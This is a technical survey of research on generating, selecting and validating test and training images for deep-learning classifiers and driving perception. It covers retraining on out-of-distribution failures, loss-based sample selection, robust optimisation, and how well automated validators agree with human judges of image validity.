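Hu and colleagues retrained 71,280 networks on image and text data. The team includes Xie and Lei Ma, who also co-wrote *Cats are not fish*. For each dataset, the team built 11 pools of new data, ranging from entirely ordinary to entirely shifted. The shifted images were rotated, sheared, moved, rescaled, brightened, changed in contrast or adversarially altered. Six selection methods each chose between 1% and 10% of a pool for labelling. In further runs on the image data, the team labelled the whole pool.

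Whether the original training data stayed in the training set mattered most. When the pool contained only shifted images and the team retrained on just a selected 10% of it, accuracy on new data rose by 48 percentage points on average, but accuracy on the original test data fell by about 30. When the team added the selected data to the original training set instead, almost all of that loss disappeared. For the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, adding only shifted images lowered accuracy on the original test data by at most 1.05 points, even with the whole pool included. The combined set also kept most of the gain on new data. Retraining on new data alone had an average advantage of at most 4.28 points there, so the combined set must have gained at least about 44 points, compared with 48 for new data alone.

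Mixing a few ordinary images in with the new ones also helped preserve accuracy on ordinary images. One MNIST network lost 29 percentage points of that accuracy when it was retrained only on shifted images, but 8 points when a tenth of the retraining images were ordinary.

These results suggest that adding valid, correctly labelled OOD images need not hurt performance much if the original data stay in the training set. They do not cover images found by searching for the network's failures, and Huang and colleagues' retraining results are less reassuring about those.

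The hierarchical method first estimates which kinds of image are common in the training data and picks seed images that are common and easy to push into an error. It then searches for errors very close to each seed. In each dataset, images with different labels differ by at least some minimum distance, and the search stays within half that distance of the seed, so the altered image should keep its label. On SVHN, no pixel may change by more than 3% of its range.

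The team added errors from this method and four others to the training set and fine-tuned the networks. Before fine-tuning, the SVHN networks classified 94.9% of ordinary test images correctly. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images after fine-tuning, and its last column gives accuracy on a fresh set of images, all of which the original networks misclassified.

| Source of added images | Ordinary accuracy, 500 added | 5,000 added | 50,000 added | Accuracy on fresh errors, 50,000 added |
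|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical testing | 93.9% | 88.7% | 80.6% | 91.3% |
| Coverage-guided testing | 94.1% | 85.7% | 76.4% | 56.6% |
| An adversarial attack (PGD) | 93.3% | 81.4% | 63.8% | 70.1% |
| Filtering with an OOD detector | 94.8% | 80.2% | 72.2% | 18.2% |
| Drawing from a learned distribution | 92.1% | 82.3% | 78.2% | 24.0% |

With 50,000 added images, hierarchical testing did the least damage, which supports staying close to the training data. But its nearly invisible alterations still lowered ordinary accuracy by 14 points. An engineer who filters errors by distribution therefore still has to check ordinary accuracy after retraining. Checking it on the training images would not be enough, because accuracy on those was still 94.4% when test accuracy had fallen to 80.6%.

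The amount added mattered as much as the source. Adding 500 images from hierarchical testing lowered ordinary accuracy by only one point and was enough for the networks to classify 51% of the fresh errors correctly. The dataset mattered too, since adding 50,000 images from any of the five sources lowered accuracy on MNIST by less than two points. The small losses that Hu and colleagues found on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST may therefore be a poor guide to harder tasks.

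The last column favours hierarchical testing because the fresh errors were themselves small alterations of common images. Hierarchical testing did far worse in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, where half the test errors came from tools that rotate and shift images. Each team's method did best on a test that included the kind of error that method finds.

A fairer comparison would be to retrain the same network twice, once on the original data plus in-distribution errors, and once on that same set with valid OOD errors added. The team would then report accuracy separately on ordinary images, on in-distribution errors, and on valid OOD errors from a tool that had supplied no training images.

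*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of choosing which test inputs to label, in 1,640 experimental scenarios. The data included driving images, for which the network predicts a steering angle. One of the methods, from Hu and colleagues, splits new data with an OOD detector, then selects the most uncertain in-distribution samples and a representative set of the OOD ones. Hu and colleagues had reported that it beat the existing methods. Zhang and colleagues found that methods designed for retraining, including this one, lost to methods designed for other purposes, and that retraining results fluctuated considerably with the number of labelled samples. They measured improvement on the part of the test pool left over after selection. If that pool mixes ordinary and shifted inputs, the overall result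 can improve even when performance on one kind gets worse.

*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) takes its final measurement on a fixed test set instead of on generated errors. Its network divides pictures of the Martian surface into types of terrain. The team added generated images to the training set, retrained the network for 100 passes through the data, and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones on the test set of AI4Mars, a collection of labelled Mars images. By this measure, images from three versions of the generator were effective for retraining. The study did not sort those images by distribution, so it does not show whether the ones most unlike the training data contributed to the gain.

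## Choosing training data by loss: what the hardest examples turn out to be

The errors in those retraining experiments came from tools that alter images. Many teams instead rank their existing data by loss and train on the highest-loss samples, assuming the network still has something to learn from them. Researchers have tested this assumption on real datasets and found that, in several, many of the highest-loss samples had wrong labels or were impossible for the model to learn.

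### Hard example mining in object detectors

Choosing training data by loss is older than deep learning. An object detector examines many regions of each image, and nearly all of them are background. Older detectors that slid a window across the image could examine 100,000 background regions for every object. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace the usual remedy for this imbalance to face detectors of the mid-1990s. Engineers trained a detector on all the faces and a small random set of background patches, ran it on more images, and added the patches it mistook for faces to the training set.

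Stopping to search for failures in this way is too slow for a deep network, which needs hundreds of thousands of small updates. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore search during each update instead. Their detector proposes about 2,000 regions per image. They compute the loss on all of them and train only on the 64 with the highest loss, skipping any region that largely overlaps one with a higher loss.

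The team measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes. The score rose from 67.2 to 69.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, from 65.7 to 69.8 on VOC 2012, and from 19.7 to 22.6 on the harder COCO collection. Training on every region, including easy ones, reached only 68.7 on VOC 2007. Results varied by object class, and on VOC 2007 the score for bottles rose from 37.8 to 46.5 while the score for aeroplanes fell from 74.6 to 71.2.

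These gains are weak evidence for adding out-of-distribution failures. Every candidate region came from a photograph already in the training set, and human-drawn boxes determined its label. A hard region might show a reflection or half a chair, but it could not come from outside the benchmark's domain.

### Subtracting the loss that will remain

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, tested the same idea on noisier data. At each step, they drew a large random batch, scored every sample, and trained on the top-scoring tenth. When they deliberately mislabelled 10% of the data and scored samples by loss, the selected samples included far more wrong labels than a random choice would have.

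They proposed a different score, the reducible holdout loss:

reducible holdout loss = loss of the current network − loss of a second network trained on held-out data

Ideally, the team would choose the sample that most reduces the loss on a held-out set of labelled samples, but this would take a separate training run for each candidate. Bayes' rule avoids these runs, because it implies that the reduction equals the candidate's loss under a model trained on the data so far, minus its loss under a model trained on both that data and the held-out set. Mindermann and colleagues simplify further by training the second model on the held-out set alone, which they need to do only once.

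Here is an example with three samples and invented probabilities *p* for the filed label. The loss is again −ln *p*.

| Sample | Current network: *p* | Loss | Second network: *p* | Loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 20 sign labelled 120 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.012 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| A pedestrian in clear view, already learnt | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A pedestrian half hidden by a van | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

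The mislabelled sign ranks first by loss, but the half-hidden pedestrian ranks first by reducible loss. The second network predicts the pedestrian's label well, which shows that the label is predictable from other data.

The next table gives the final test accuracy for three ways of selecting samples. Clothing-1M contains over a million clothing pictures from the web, many of them mislabeled.

| Training data | Random selection | Highest loss | Highest reducible loss |
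|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels wrong | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CINIC-10 | 80% | 36% | 83% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 72% |

High-loss selection beat random selection on clean CIFAR-10 but collapsed once a tenth of the labels were wrong. It also did badly on CINIC-10 without added noise. On Clothing-1M, selection by reducible loss needed two passes through the data to match the best accuracy that random selection reached in 50. Averaged over several network designs, it needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection. The second network used to calculate reducible loss was right on only 62% of images, so it does not have to be very accurate.

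The second network can learn the intended domain only from the held-out data. Suppose the current network gives the correct label of a heavy-snow picture a probability of 0.01. If the held-out images all date from April to October, the second network may do no better than 0.012, and the picture scores 0.2, the same as the mislabelled sign. If the held-out set includes labelled winter streets and the second network reaches 0.8, the same picture scores 4.4 and goes to the top of the list. Mindermann and colleagues suggest using this effect to correct for a biased training set, by training the second network on unbiased data. A manufacturer could likewise build the held-out set to match the car's ODD, but it would have to collect and label some winter images first.

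### Questions that a model could not learn

Calculating loss requires labels, so when labels are expensive, teams use active learning, which relies partly on the current model's uncertainty to choose which unlabelled samples people should label next. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight such methods on visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture, using five models and four datasets. Each run started with 5% to 50% of the data labelled, and each round added labels for another 10% and retrained the model.

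The active-learning methods showed little or no improvement over random selection, and some did worse. To find out why, the team trained a model on all the data and recorded, for each example, the average probability it gave to the correct answer during training and how much that probability varied. For 25–30% of examples, the probability started low and stayed low. The methods chose many of these examples early and moved on to easier ones only as these ran low.

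Karamcheti and colleagues then read 100 of the hard examples from each of the two largest datasets. Few were labelling mistakes, and all fell into a handful of recognisable groups. Some questions required reading text in the picture, such as the first word on a black car. Others needed outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Still others had more than one correct answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects. The researchers call these groups collective outliers, because each example looks ordinary by itself.

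When the team removed half of the pool, mostly such examples, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing 25% helped less, and removing 10% less still. The deletion rule was crude because it removed examples whose average probability multiplied by its variability was small, and this product is also small for easy examples that the model always gets right. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from deleting redundant examples. The rule also needs every label in advance, so researchers can use it to explain the failure but not to prevent it.

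Whether an example is unlearnable depends on the model as well as the example. A model that could read would have learned from the question about the black car. A pedestrian who covers six pixels in one camera's image might be unlearnable from that image but useful for training when captured by a sharper camera. If such pedestrians are inside the ODD, dropping them from the training set does not remove the hazard, and the engineer may need a better sensor or a larger network.

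### Training for the worst-off samples

Some training methods concentrate on high-loss samples by design. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss under an unfavourable reweighting of the data instead of the average loss. One version minimises the average loss over the worst fraction α of samples. No group making up at least α of the data can have a higher average loss than this worst fraction, so reducing the worst-fraction loss lowers the limit on every such group's loss, including groups that nobody has thought to label. This is attractive for safety work, where the neglected group might be people in wheelchairs.

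In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) explain why the method often performs poorly. With α = 0.1, training uses only the tenth of samples with the highest loss and gives each one ten times its ordinary weight. If 2% of all samples are mislabelled and they all fall in that tenth, they make up a fifth of what the network trains on.

Zhai and colleagues demonstrated the effect on COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. On the original data, DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated from one pass to the next. They then trained a model normally and deleted the 200 samples with the highest loss, and did this for five rounds, removing 1,000 of the 5,049 samples. DRO was accurate and stable on the remaining data. They did not check whether the deleted samples were outliers, and they acknowledge that the procedure might discard good ones.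 Their follow-up test is more convincing. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ordinary training but made DRO perform much worse.

Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of samples with the highest loss in each batch and trains on the worst of the rest. In a batch of 200 with ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, it drops the two worst samples and concentrates on roughly the next 20. The team tested it on predicting whether a person has blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Accuracy on the worst of 16 overlapping groups was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with DRO and 72.2% with DORO. With another version of DRO, discarding the highest-loss samples raised this accuracy only from 67.8% to 68.3%, well within the margin of error.

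*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the filter also has no guarantee of converging and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data. The filter relies on the current model's losses, so it keeps outliers that the model has already fitted, because their losses are low.

### When the rare case is the one that matters

Engineers who favour training on hard cases can object that average accuracy is the wrong target in safety work, and the CelebA results support them. Ordinary training had the best average accuracy, 95.0%, but its accuracy on the worst group was close to chance. DRO raised accuracy on that group by about 12 points and lowered average accuracy by 12 points, a trade a safety engineer might well accept.

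The objection also applies to one of the experiments by Mindermann and colleagues. They kept every image from 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and only 6% of the images from the rest. High-loss selection chose more images from the rare classes than random selection did, and they count this as a fault because those classes seldom appear in the test data. In driving data, the rare class could be a child on a scooter. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that selection by reducible loss might neglect rare groups, and again suggest a held-out set that represents those groups properly.

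Filtering out the highest losses carries the same risk. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the photographs, so a filter that drops 1% could remove the whole group if its members had the highest losses. In one series of runs by Zhai and colleagues, accuracy on the worst group peaked when the filter dropped 0.5% of samples. They could find that peak because their validation data included group labels. They say that choosing a model without such labels is very hard and that they had not solved the problem, so someone still has to decide which groups matter before training starts.

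Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) argue in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that listing difficult driving situations one by one does not scale, and propose recognising them from the distribution of the training data. This method could find candidates that nobody thought of. But an image's distance from the training data does not indicate whether it belongs to the task, as the brightened clothes and handwritten digits showed.

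Selection also can't supply cases that the data lack. *Learning What Matters* (2025), which chooses training samples for a vision-language model by their error, reports smaller gains on questions about charts and questions in Chinese, each of which made up only about 1% of the available data. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) goes further, claiming that driving events such as a car spinning on the spot or rolling over are so inherently rare that collecting more data will not close the gap, and it generates them instead.

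### Generating hard images

Training a generator to produce images on which the network does badly may add only a small benefit. The road-defect method described earlier rewards its generator for raising the detector's loss. In the component tests in *Joint Training of Image Generator and Detector for Road Defect Detection*, adding generated images without this reward raised the F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, from 61.47 to 62.52. Adding a term that makes the images more realistic raised it to 62.94, and adding the reward raised it to 63.13. The reward therefore contributed 0.19 points of the total gain of 1.66.

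Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) report a much larger benefit in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*. They train a classifier entirely on generated images until its accuracy on real photographs stops improving. They then steer the generator towards images the classifier is unsure about, add these to the training set, and resume training. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, 400,000 images made this way matched the accuracy of 3 million made without steering. Real photographs still worked far better. In a separate comparison, 130,000 of them gave 88.5% accuracy, while 1.9 million generated images gave 74.3%.

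The steering uses entropy instead of loss. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, so it can be low even when the loss is high. If a network gives 99% probability to 20 for the sign labelled 120, the loss is 4.6 but the entropy is only about 0.06. Steering by entropy therefore doesn't favour wrong labels like this one. Entropy can still be high for a smear that is half pedestrian and half lamp post, so steering by it may produce more such smears.

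As Askari-Hemmat and colleagues increased the strength of steering, accuracy rose and then fell. The same happened as they generated more ordinary images, up to 2.4 million, and kept only the 130,000 with the highest entropy. They suspect that harmful outliers caused the decline. However, their mathematical model predicts a similar rise and fall for a simple classifier whose training labels are all correct, so choosing only borderline cases can be harmful even when every image is good. The best choice of images also changed during training. Steered pictures of school buses had odd colours early on and odd shapes and viewpoints later, which is a reason to search again after each round instead of keeping one fixed list of failures.

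In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) aim the generator at whole driving scenes. They use nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six car-mounted cameras, and in each round choose the 75 of its 150 validation scenes on which the detector does worst. For each one, the software retrieves training scenes with a similar layout and car movement. An AI agent then edits those scenes by changing the weather or inserting objects, guided by the object types that the detector handled worst. A video generator turns the edited scenes into training clips. Three rounds raised mean average precision from 39.82 to 45.98. Regenerating the training set without targeting used about twice as many generated frames but raised it only to 41.89.

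Yao and colleagues scored the detector on the same 150 scenes they had used to choose the targets. No validation image entered the training set, but the added weather and objects were tailored to that set's failures, so the gain on new roads may be smaller. The comparison with randomly chosen targets doesn't show how much the targeting helped, because it measures how many objects the agent inserted, not the detector's accuracy afterwards. The team also tried having the agent plan all its edits at once, without seeing the results. The software then accepted 117 of 1,248 insertions that had changed nothing in the picture, which can leave a box labelled "pedestrian" around empty road. Such a box would produce a high loss, so a search for failures could select it again in the next round.

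*Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (Röhrich, Gleißner and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating only the surroundings. It deals with segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The method finds the classes in each real photograph about which the network is least certain, keeps their pixels unchanged, and has an image generator redraw everything else. Training computes the loss only on the original pixels. A real bus might appear in a new street, but the network isn't scored on how it labels the street, even if the street looks wrong.

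The test used a tenth of the Cityscapes training images and measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions. One round raised the overlap from 69.60% to 71.67%, and three rounds raised it to 72.24%. Keeping randomly chosen classes instead of uncertain ones gave 70.61%, so choosing by uncertainty helped. When the team let the generator alter the kept pixels slightly and also trained on the redrawn ones, the score was 69.10%, lower than with real data alone. Rare classes improved most. Over three rounds, the overlap rose from 56.83% to 68.77% for buses and from 56.04% to 65.28% for trains, but changed by less than a tenth of a point for road and vegetation.

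## Can people or software tell which generated images are valid?

Röhrich and colleagues avoided the problem of bad generated images by computing the loss only on real pixels. A team that wants to train on whole generated images has to find and remove the invalid ones, either by paying people to look at every image or by running a validator. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often people and validators agree.

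They ran five generators against classifiers for three datasets: the MNIST digits, the SVHN house numbers and ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. DeepXplore alters pixels by adding patches or changing the brightness of the whole image, and DLFuzz does so by adding faint noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative model, which then generates a new image. DeepJanus turns a digit into an outline, moves the outline's control points and redraws the digit. The starting images were all 5s for the digit datasets and all pizzas for ImageNet. For each digit dataset, each tool produced 100 images that the classifier labeled differently from the starting label. All the tools except DeepJanus, which could not outline photographs, also produced 20 such images for ImageNet.

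The team hired 220 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, and had two of them judge each image. For digit images, they picked one of the ten digits or answered that the image was not a digit. An image counted as valid if people could name what it showed, even if it looked unrealistic. The team dropped images when the two people disagreed about validity.

### Turning an autoencoder into a validator

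Both validators in the study use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that list. "Variational" means that the encoder gives a mean and a variance for each number, and the decoder uses values drawn at random from those distributions. Training penalises differences between the image and its reconstruction, and also penalises the encoder when its distributions differ from a standard normal distribution.

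To build a validator, a team trains an autoencoder on the same images as the classifier, then measures how badly it reconstructs each new image. An autoencoder trained on digits should reconstruct a digit well and a shoe badly. The validator rejects any image whose error is above a threshold, so which images it rejects depends heavily on how the team sets that threshold.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduced the validator that Riccio and Tonella call DAIV. Its decoder gives a mean and a spread for every pixel, and the software uses these to compute how probable the original image is. Choosing the threshold requires an anomaly set, which contains images the same size as the training images but showing different things. Dola and colleagues used the clothes in Fashion-MNIST for MNIST and the CIFAR-10 photographs for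 SVHN.

The software tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that are digits) and recall (the share of digits that it accepts). If a threshold accepts 95 of 100 digits and 5 of 100 images of clothes, precision and recall are both 0.95, and so is the F-measure. The best thresholds reached 0.99 on MNIST and 0.94 on SVHN. The validator can therefore tell digits from clothes or photographs, but these scores do not measure whether it can tell a legible digit from an illegible one.

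*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, which needs no anomaly set and was designed to warn that a simulated car was about to crash or leave the road. SelfOracle averages the squared difference between original and redrawn pixels. If the error at each pixel roughly follows a normal curve, this average roughly follows a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities. SelfOracle fits this Gamma distribution to the errors on the training images by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make those errors most probable.

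The team then chooses a false-alarm rate ε, the share of familiar images it is willing to reject. With *F* as the cumulative distribution of the fitted curve, the threshold is

θ = *F*⁻¹(1 − ε)

In Stocco and colleagues' driving-image example, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15. The threshold is then about 1.7 times the average error for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and about 2.25 times for a rate of 0.01%. Riccio and Tonella used 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject only about one familiar image in 10,000, but this rate does not determine how many invalid images it accepts.

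### How often the validators agreed with people

On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people on 78%, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. But people judged most of the images valid, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them on 88%, averaged the same way.

The validators also rejected few of the invalid images. Across the three datasets, both assessors judged 95 images invalid. DAIV rejected 40 of these and SelfOracle 29. But 30 of the 95 were house numbers from DeepJanus, a set in which DAIV rejected every image, valid or not, and SelfOracle rejected all but one. Of the other 65 invalid images, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none.

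DAIV misjudged most of the DeepXplore MNIST images on which the assessors agreed. It discarded 65 of the 93, all of them valid, and 18 of the 28 it passed were invalid. MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so a little noise there makes an image unlike anything in the training set, though a person ignores it. DeepXplore's brightness changes turned some digits into almost uniformly white or black images that nobody could read. An autoencoder trained on mostly black images can probably reconstruct a nearly black one easily.

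On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image as valid, including some from Sinvad that people saw as a meaningless jumble. Riccio and Tonella argue that ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it learns to redraw almost any texture or edge, whatever the whole picture shows. DAIV's anomaly set for ImageNet consisted of celebrity faces, and the autoencoder redrew many of these well too, so no threshold cleanly separated them from the ImageNet images.

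SelfOracle agreed with people about seven percentage points more often than DAIV. Tonella helped develop SelfOracle, and the very low false-alarm rate also favoured it, because a validator that rejects few images scores well when most images are valid.

Whether an image counts as valid also depends on the generative model used to check it. Dola and colleagues found that DAIV's autoencoder rejected an average of 42% of the tests from three generators. They then repeated the exercise with PixelCNN++, which calculates an image's probability pixel by pixel. The autoencoder had rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's images for three of the four MNIST networks and less than 1% for the fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected all of them for all four networks. Yet both models had an F-measure of 0.99 for telling digits from clothes. When Riccio and Tonella showed people 100 MNIST images from DLFuzz,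 the assessors agreed on 99 and judged all of those valid.

### Valid images with the wrong label

Neither validator uses the image's label, so neither can detect that a 5 has become a different digit. The next table shows how much this matters for the SVHN house numbers. The human figures exclude images the assessors disagreed on.

| Generator | Passed by DAIV | Passed by SelfOracle | Valid to people | Share of valid images that kept their label |
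|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |

Both validators passed all of Sinvad's images, and people accepted 90% of them as house numbers. Only 9% of those still showed a 5, or about six images out of 67, so retraining on this batch with the starting label would mostly train the network on wrong labels. As with the 20 sign labelled 120, some of the images may not be failures, because the classifier may have identified the new digit correctly.

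People can fix this because the assessors said which digit they saw. A team could relabel each image with that digit and keep only the images the classifier still gets wrong. But people would have to check every image, which the validator was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another idea is to give the generator a label for each image. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) use an autoencoder whose decoder receives a class label along with the list of numbers, so every image comes with a label. They also favour numbers close to the average in their search, because rare combinations tend to produce unrealistic images. But when they plot MNIST digits by the numbers an ordinary autoencoder produces, the 4s and 9s overlap, and they note that an image generated from the overlap can look like both.

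Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, found that telling a generator which class to produce did not guarantee valid images. They compared VAEs with two kinds of generator that do receive the class: a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones, and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description. For each generator, a genetic algorithm altered the numbers from which an image is generated until the classifier's answer changed. The study used 364 human assessors, again two per image, and no automated validators, because those check only the distribution, not the label.

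On SVHN, with the larger of two step sizes, the three generators produced 244 failures. Both assessors accepted 78 of these as house numbers, and only 27 kept their label. The GAN kept the label in 15 of its 30 valid images, even though it had received the class as an input. Results for the diffusion model varied widely between tasks:

| Task (diffusion model, larger steps) | Failures | Valid to both assessors | Valid and kept the label |
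|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN house numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Stable Diffusion did best on large photographs, which is encouraging for street scenes. However, assessors on the ImageNet tasks could also answer "another real-world object", which presumably counted as valid, so the standard was looser on those tasks. Of the 82 valid teddy-bear images, 36 no longer showed a teddy bear.

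A validator can also check the label directly. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) uses an object detector to test whether a generated image contains the object it should. The detector agreed with seven people on 521 of 699 images (75%). It rejected 99 images that contained the object and passed 79 that did not. If the validator and the detector under test miss similar objects, the validator will tend to reject the valid images that reveal the detector's failures.

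### What a filter throws away

A validator with 78% accuracy can still discard more valid images than invalid ones. Suppose a search returns 1,000 failures, of which 100 are invalid, and the validator is right 78% of the time on both valid and invalid images. It discards 78 invalid images and 198 valid ones, so about 72% of what it discards is valid. It keeps 702 valid images and 22 invalid ones, which lowers the invalid share from 10% to 3%. If half of the failures had been invalid, only 22% of the discarded images would have been valid. To predict what share of the discarded images will be valid, a team therefore needs a rough estimate of how many of its failures are invalid, which it can get by checking a small random sample by hand.

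The validators that Riccio and Tonella tested did worse than the one in this example. Among the images the assessors agreed on, 84% of those DAIV discarded were valid, as were 79% of those SelfOracle discarded.

These validators discard the images that look least like the training data, so a generator that can easily make more images may still not replace the valid ones that are lost. If a manufacturer has only summer recordings, a validator could remove most of the snowy images that the search was meant to find.

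The argument for filtering anyway is that adding an invalid image to a training set can do more harm than leaving out a valid one. DAIV and SelfOracle are poor filters for this purpose because together they detected only ten of the 65 invalid images that did not come from DeepJanus.

### When people disagree

Human judgement is unreliable for some datasets. The two assessors disagreed on 134 of the 500 SVHN images (27%) and on half of Sinvad's 20 ImageNet images. SVHN's house-number images are only 32 pixels wide, and even the real ones can be hard to read.

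Riccio and Tonella left the disputed images out of their accuracy figures. But if one person accepts an image and another rejects it, people can't confidently label it, so there is a good case for calling it invalid. SelfOracle accepted 110 of the 134 disputed house-number images as valid, so counting all 134 as invalid would lower its accuracy on SVHN from 76% to 60%. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) is more open about doubtful cases. Its assessors can answer "Unsure" when asked whether an image still fits its original label, and it reports the share of "Unsure" answers as an ambiguity score.

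Even if all assessors agree about an image, it may still be outside the classifier's operational design domain. In the survey, assessors identified the digit in each image but were not told where the classifier was meant to work. People could read many of DeepJanus's black-and-white outlines, but a system that reads house numbers from colour photographs may never encounter one.

### Newer validators

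Zhang, Keung and colleagues tested four validators on MNIST and on road images from Udacity's driving dataset in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). The validators were DAIV, PixelCNN++, DeepKNN and DeepSVDD. The last two compare images by the features a neural network extracts from them instead of by their pixels. DeepKNN measures the distance from a new image to its 50th or 100th nearest neighbour in the training set. DeepSVDD trains a network to map the training images into a small sphere and rejects any image that falls outside it.

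DeepXplore (in three versions), DLFuzz and Sinvad each altered 100 images per dataset. Volunteers judged the results, with a third person breaking ties. For the driving images, they said whether a car's camera was likely to record such a scene, for example whether they could see the road clearly and steer with confidence. This question relates more closely to the intended domain than asking which digit an image shows. The last row of the table gives the score for accepting every image, calculated from the volunteers' judgements.

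| Validator | Agreement with people, MNIST | Agreement with people, driving images |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 49% | 62% |
| DAIV | 51% | 60% |
| DeepSVDD | 69% | 77% |
| DeepKNN | 72% | 72% |
| Accepting every image | 84% | 75% |

Only DeepSVDD on driving images did better than accepting every image, and by less than two points. The volunteers judged all 100 of Sinvad's driving images invalid because they were far too blurred, but DAIV, DeepSVDD and DeepKNN accepted nearly all of them. PixelCNN++ rejected 75 of them, but it also rejected all 100 of DLFuzz's driving images, which the volunteers had judged valid.

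A validator's score may be more useful for guiding a generator than for filtering its output. When Zhang, Keung and colleagues added DeepSVDD's score to the objective that DeepXplore maximises, the volunteers judged 85% of its brightened or darkened road scenes valid, up from 75%. Other combinations improved less, and several could not improve because all their images were already valid.

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, got much better results with a validator that learns from human judgements of validity. They worked with SmartInside AI, a company whose networks are used to detect damage to power-grid equipment. The company wanted to test a network for Canadian weather using photographs from South Korea, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog or snow, each at three strengths, to 847 photographs. Only 54% of the altered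 images in the final dataset were valid, so accepting every image would have worked badly here.

The software compares each altered image with its original, using 13 measures of similarity. Some compare pixels, and others compare features extracted by a trained network. A person first labels a small share of the pairs as valid or invalid, and a simple classifier learns which combinations of similarity scores indicate a valid alteration. The classifier then labels every pair for which its confidence is above a set level. A person labels a random batch of the remaining pairs, the software retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats until every pair is labeled.

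When people labelled 19.5% of the pairs by hand, 96% of the final verdicts were correct. Labelling 43% by hand raised this to 99%. These figures count the hand-labelled pairs as correct. On the remaining pairs, the software's accuracy was about 95% and 98%, respectively. For a public set of altered CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 49% by hand to reach 96% overall accuracy and 82% to reach 99%. With the same amount of human labelling, the method was on average at least 12.9% more accurate than two validators that each used a single measure, one of which was an autoencoder's error.

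The team dropped about 13% of the power-grid images because two trained labellers disagreed on them, which hides some of the difficulty. The labellers could spot distortions and objects that made no sense, but they could not tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked after the model added snow. Experts at the company therefore had to review every image the labellers passed. A street scene raises the same problem if the label depends on a detail that the generator may have painted over, such as a distant pedestrian. The validator also needs an original image for comparison, so it can't judge a scene generated from text alone. SmartInside AI did not select the images based on network failures, so the validator may be less accurate on a collection of failures.

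### Limits on detecting unfamiliar images

Dola and colleagues used only MNIST and SVHN because they knew generative models could fail badly on other data. For example, a VAE trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs can assign higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to the photographs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) conclude that comparing likelihoods alone can't identify the training set or images like it. For one family of models, their analysis shows that SVHN would still get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 whatever values training gave the parameters.

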